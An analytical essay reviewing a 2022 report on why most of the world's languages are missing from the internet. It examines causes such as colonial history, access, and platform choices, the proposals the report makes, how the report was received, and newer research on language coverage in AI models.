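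Indigemoji is an app from central Australia with 90 images of Arrernte life. According to Indigemoji's own account, 960 young people helped create them with senior cultural advisers, over seven weeks of workshops at the public library in Alice Springs. The images are stickers, which people insert into messages as pictures, so the group could release them without the Unicode organisation's approval, which is required for new emoji characters.

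People downloaded the app 40,000 times in its first week. Arrernte has only a few thousand speakers, so most of those people probably didn't speak it, and the figure is better evidence of public interest than of use of the language. The arrangements behind the app are close to what Soria asks for. Each artist keeps the copyright in their work, and Indigemoji will not make stickers about other peoples' cultures but offers to teach those peoples how to make their own. Kaytetye people released their own set in 2023.

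Yescas Martínez proposed to write about free software among Mixe and Zapotec people in Mexico, including a language-learning app and workshops at what he called the Xhidza Penguin School. He connected free software, which anyone may copy and change, with *compartencia*, his community's philosophy of sharing.

Foster proposed adding the indigenous names of Caribbean islands and places to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that stores the names of things in many languages. She wanted to label each name with its own language and generate a map from them. One difficulty was that European researchers had classified both the Taíno people and their language, once spoken in Jamaica, Cuba, Puerto Rico and Haiti, as extinct. Foster argues that the Taíno live on in the speech and ancestry of people whom others class as Black or Latinx. Her objection also applies to the figure of 7,000 languages,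 which excludes languages that researchers have declared extinct before anyone checks whether they are online.

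## What the report concluded and how it was received

The organisers concluded that most languages are missing from the internet mainly for political reasons. They accept that missing keyboards and fonts are real problems, but think they persist because of who held power in the past and who holds it now. Vrana and colleagues had already taken this position in 2020, writing that building a multilingual internet is a technical process but, "even more critically", a social and political one.

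The report's historical argument starts with the European companies and governments that spread English, Spanish, French and a few other languages through colonization from the 16th century on. Sneha writes that the gaps are older than digital technology and that many come from colonial ways of producing knowledge. According to OpenGlobalRights, the advantage carried over to computers. The powerful states whose agencies and companies designed the early technology could also afford fast connections and computer lessons in schools.

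The organisers also blame companies' current choices. Some of the best evidence for this comes from outside the report. Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* reports that in 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar and four moderators who spoke Burmese. Its software translated a call for mass killing as a harmless sentence about a rainbow. Burmese fonts that didn't follow the Unicode standard made translation harder, but Leung argues that Facebook could have solved the problem and didn't make it a priority, despite having so many users in Myanmar.

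### Other explanations for the gaps

The number of speakers seems to explain only part of the difference in support between languages. The Wikipedia comparison is evidence of this, and so is *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, in which Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explains about 30% of the variation in model counts. A language with ten times as many speakers has, on average, only about twice as many models. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million.

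Differences in internet access explain some of the rest. Graham and Dittus review the possible causes in *Who are the map-makers?*, a chapter of their book. In 2019, fewer than a quarter of people were online in more than half of African countries, and in some parts of the world a broadband connection cost more than the average monthly wage. Access has improved since then, but Leung reports that only 34% of people in the least developed countries were online in 2025, against 74% worldwide.

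Access can't be the whole explanation either. Graham and Dittus divided each country's anonymous Wikipedia edits by its number of internet users, and found that internet users in Europe and North America still contributed at least ten times as much as those elsewhere. In an earlier study, Graham and two colleagues found that better connections led to more editing only in countries where people already edited a lot. They suspect that contributing becomes more attractive once people have something useful to read in their own language.

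Time, education and published sources matter too. Editing Wikipedia is skilled, unpaid work, which is hard to fit around subsistence farming or two jobs. Editors also have to cite published sources, which a community that passes on its knowledge by word of mouth may not have. In one sample of English articles, 80% of the cited publishers were in countries where English is the main language.

Defenders of the report's diagnosis can reply that these inequalities have historical causes. Many of the countries with expensive broadband and few publishers are former colonies, so colonial history may still affect the internet partly through gaps in income or literacy. This is a good explanation of where the inequalities came from, but it implies different remedies. If colonial history affects the internet mainly through poverty and schooling, cheaper connections and more local newspapers might do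 more for the Malagasy Wikipedia than any change a technology company could make.

Colonial history helps explain why so many indigenous languages in California and Queensland have no AI models, although both places are rich. It explains less about Wu Chinese, for which Occhini and colleagues find only ten models despite its roughly 80 million speakers, or Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language they place near the bottom. Wu is weak online largely because Chinese governments promoted Mandarin, and Ethiopia was independent except for a few years of Italian occupation. Several Saami languages in Finland do far better than their number of speakers would suggest, which the researchers attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages.

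The wider idea of "power and privilege" covers all these cases, since in each one a government favoured some languages over others. But it is so broad that almost any poorly supported language would seem to confirm it. A real test would have to separate the effects of colonial history from those of wealth, language policy and number of speakers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* describes a statistical analysis of this kind but gives no results. The paper also refers to about 2,000 widely used languages with "millions of speakers" and almost no digital presence, which can't be right, because only a few hundred languages have a million or more speakers.

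Bible translations may be the most direct link between colonial history and current technology. Occhini and colleagues found that languages with a Bible translation tend to have more AI models, after accounting for the number of speakers. Developers value these translations because having the same text in many languages helps them train translation software. Missionaries produced many of the translations, and Pozo, Alonso and Berríos point out in their APC article that most of the world's writing systems developed through colonization rather than through the speakers themselves. Colonization therefore left some marginalized languages better prepared for computers than others. The translations may not be the reason these languages have more models, though, because a language with a Bible often also has schools and other books.

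Finally, some people prefer a larger language. The Internet Society's *A more inclusive Internet for who?* describes research in which English was more useful and popular than the local language in Uganda, and a route to social and economic mobility in India. British rule helps explain why English is so useful in both countries. But adding menus in Luganda, a major Ugandan language, wouldn't change which language employers ask for. Pozo, Alonso and Berríos say that the technology industry is "not entirely responsible" for the missing languages.

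### What the organisers want people to do

According to the Mozilla Foundation essay, the report's summary ends with actions for groups including open-source projects, governments and publishers. The demands in the APC article draw on the report, which took up much of what participants proposed in London in 2019. The London participants didn't always name who should act, so for some proposals the table below lists the group best placed to carry them out.

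| Who would act | Proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Get communities' consent before collecting language data, and give speakers a central part in building tools | APC |
| Standards organisations | Treat speakers' participation as a human right | APC |
| Governments | Make international agreements about the internet's languages, for example through UNESCO | Vrana and colleagues |
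| Open-source projects | Translate website software, and let people search oral archives using sounds and pictures | Vrana and colleagues |
| Publishers | Produce 300 children's books in 30 marginalized languages | Vrana and colleagues |
| Communities | Run their own archives and servers, and let people withdraw consent for recordings | Vrana and colleagues |

The children's books are the most concrete proposal. Each would draw on a basic feminist vocabulary of 1,500 words, and the participants listed the animators, designers and project managers they would need. Most of the other proposals are about who should make decisions and are much vaguer about what to build or how to pay for it. For a trial of search in an oral language such as Zapotec, the list of resources needed was "money" and "researchers/techies".

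The proposals are also hard to reconcile with the scale of the problem. Dittus told the launch audience that the question is now how to support 7,000 languages, rather than one or two more, but asking for consent and designing tools with speakers takes time in every community. The organisers faced this problem themselves when they translated the report. They chose to recruit human translators instead of using automatic translation, and the site reached nine languages. Speakers may well prefer waiting for good tools to getting poor ones immediately, but the organisers don't explain how their approach could reach thousands of languages.

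### A friendly reception from nearby

Most of the early attention came from people who had worked on the report or knew its makers. The Mozilla Foundation essayist had reviewed it before publication and felt "humbled and refreshed" by its stories. The essay connects the findings to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech recordings, and calls the report an invitation to "critical friendship", but it doesn't criticise the report's methods or conclusions. Whose Knowledge?'s *February 23* also lists Hillary Juma of the Mozilla Foundation among the "friends" who spoke at the launch. Whose Knowledge?'s *Mozfest 2022* (2022) records a session at Mozilla's festival that March with Dittus, Sneha, Mizouni and Darmawan.

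Rising Voices, which helps underrepresented communities take part online, recommended the report in its March newsletter but didn't assess it. The article in OpenGlobalRights is more substantial and mentions no connection to the project. Its author uses the platform, Wikipedia and map studies to argue that companies and governments have human rights duties towards speakers of marginalized languages. The author also responds to the objection that most internet users know a larger second language, arguing that becoming fluent takes schooling or long exposure and that many of the most disadvantaged people have had neither. The author takes the report's figures as given, and the article's recommendations to companies and governments are the author's own.

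The Wikipedia findings reached a more expert audience on 15 June 2022, at a research event run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The slides present the report's essay on the language geography of Wikipedia (Wikimedia, 2022). The invitation listed the talk alongside research by Jisung Yoon on how knowledge spreads between languages.

The closest thing to an objection came from Peter (2022), a subscriber to the mailing list, who replied to that invitation. Perhaps with Yoon's talk in mind, he wrote that it would be unsurprising if a Wikipedia didn't cover places where nobody speaks its language. His point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the English Wikipedia has far more articles than the Malagasy one about places in Madagascar. He also noted that editors can't write articles from sources that none of them can read, which agrees with what Graham and Dittus say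 about sources.

No detailed critical review of the report seems to have appeared, probably in part because it is a website rather than a journal article, and academics who want to discuss the Wikipedia and map research can turn to the book instead. Scholars were also reaching similar conclusions independently. Zaugg, Hossain and Molloy submitted *Digitally-disadvantaged languages* (2022), which describes much the same problem, five months before the report's launch.

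The campaign's simplest numbers have spread more widely than its research, sometimes with errors. DataScientia's *The many languages missing from the internet* cites Whose Knowledge? for the claim that 7% of languages appear in "published online material", but the campaign's figure was for published books.

### Other ways of measuring languages online

Daniel Pimienta, who has long worked on measuring languages online, shares the organisers' complaint about the lack of data. Pimienta (2022), in *Resource*, calls the existing sources scarce and "often strongly biased". His Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI) combines many data sources to estimate each language's share of the internet.

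Pimienta counts people under every language they speak, including second languages. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT* (2022) starts from 7.2 billion people and 10.4 billion speakers, an average of 1.43 languages each. The report's headline about ten languages probably comes from a table that counts only one language per person, which leaves out almost a third of that total. Pimienta puts the uncertainty of his own method at about 20% in either direction. According to Mike Field, who writes on the observatory's website, an earlier version covered only the 329 languages with more than a million speakers. That left out about 95% of the world's languages, including Arrernte and Chindali, which the report covers through stories.

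Pimienta's observatory also thinks common web statistics exaggerate the importance of English. OBDILCI (2026) argues that fewer than 20% of the people websites want to reach understand English, and blames biased sources for the belief that English dominates. Such bias can arise when a survey assigns every website a single language. A company site in 20 languages with an English home page would then count as English.

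The argument made by Pimienta and his colleagues casts doubt on the claim in Pozo, Alonso and Berríos's APC article that about 60% of online content is available only in English. Measuring that share requires a survey that can recognise when a site offers the same content in other languages. Pimienta and his colleagues aren't criticising the report, whose counts of menus, articles and map listings don't depend on web surveys.

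Other researchers measure whether the necessary technology exists at all. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* cites work by Simons and colleagues, who checked 143 platforms and tools and found full digital support for only 33 languages. *Surveying the Technology Support of Languages* (2024) compares several recent attempts to measure such support and finds that they all show a digital divide between languages, despite using different methods. This agreement is good evidence for the report's general finding, but it can't confirm a particular number, such as the 500 languages or the 90% of Africans, because the standards differ.

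### What has changed since 2022

Automatic translation now covers many more languages. Google Translate added about 100 in June 2024, bringing its total to 244, according to OBDILCI. Verdict reports that Meta has worked with native speakers on translation for 55 African languages. But 244 is only about 3% of the world's languages, and Google's translations can be poor even for languages it supports.

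Occhini and colleagues argue that the gaps between languages are widening even as coverage improves. They used archived copies of Hugging Face from every December between 2020 and 2025. English gained as many as 50,000 new models in a single year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four a year. The site scores 0.91 on a scale where 0 means all languages have equally many models and 1 means a single language has them all. When languages are ranked by number of models, the number falls more steeply after about the 116th language, and most of the languages above that point have official status somewhere.

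These figures probably exaggerate how much further behind smaller languages have fallen. The researchers themselves say that another English model adds little, whereas a first working model for Kuanyama would give its speakers something new. The count is a better guide to where developers put their effort than to what speakers can do, because it doesn't measure quality and misses commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose models many people use without visiting Hugging Face.

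The researchers also identify 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models but seem to have the text, connections or other resources to support more. This could help the organisers turn their general demands into a list of languages to start with. But the researchers stress that being able to build a tool for a language doesn't mean its speakers want one.

Older parts of the internet are changing more slowly. Elena Plexida of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, told a meeting that only 26% of email servers accept addresses in non-Latin scripts, according to Digital Watch's *Preserving languages in a digital world*. Another speaker said that fewer than 0.1% of websites have content in African languages. Official policy has moved closer to the organisers' position. The *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* treats language rights as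 human rights and recommends that communities lead the development of tools for endangered languages. The 2022 report may have had little influence on this change, since UN declarations on minorities and indigenous peoples had supported similar rights for years.

### From missing web pages to chatbots

Whose Knowledge? has since extended the report's argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. In *The language of power*, it presents an article that Pozo, Alonso and Berríos wrote for APC. They argue that languages with little text online provide little training data, so the models work badly for people who speak them. Companies hire people in poorer countries to improve the data, but mostly for English and other dominant languages. The models also reflect the outlook of the people who wrote most of the internet, and may pass it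 on to everyone else.

The first part of this argument has some support. Occhini and colleagues found more models for languages with larger collections of text and speech, although developers may also collect more data for languages they already plan to support. The article's claim that chatbots rely on models designed primarily for English is less convincing now, because developers train the main models on many languages. A model can also use what it learns from a large language to do better in a related small one, which helps Sardinian, a language close to Italian, more than Basque, which has no known relatives.

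*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* adds that the problem could reinforce itself. If a chatbot handles a language badly, people may use the chatbot in English instead, leaving even less text in that language for the next model to learn from. The paper has no data over time to test this.

Pozo, Alonso and Berríos want developers to start with fairly small datasets governed by communities. This could produce less capable models, at least at first, since communities may decide to keep some of their material private. They have good reasons to want that choice. Zaugg and colleagues warn that speakers of digitally disadvantaged languages are vulnerable to surveillance, and police can also use a model built to serve a community to monitor what its members write.
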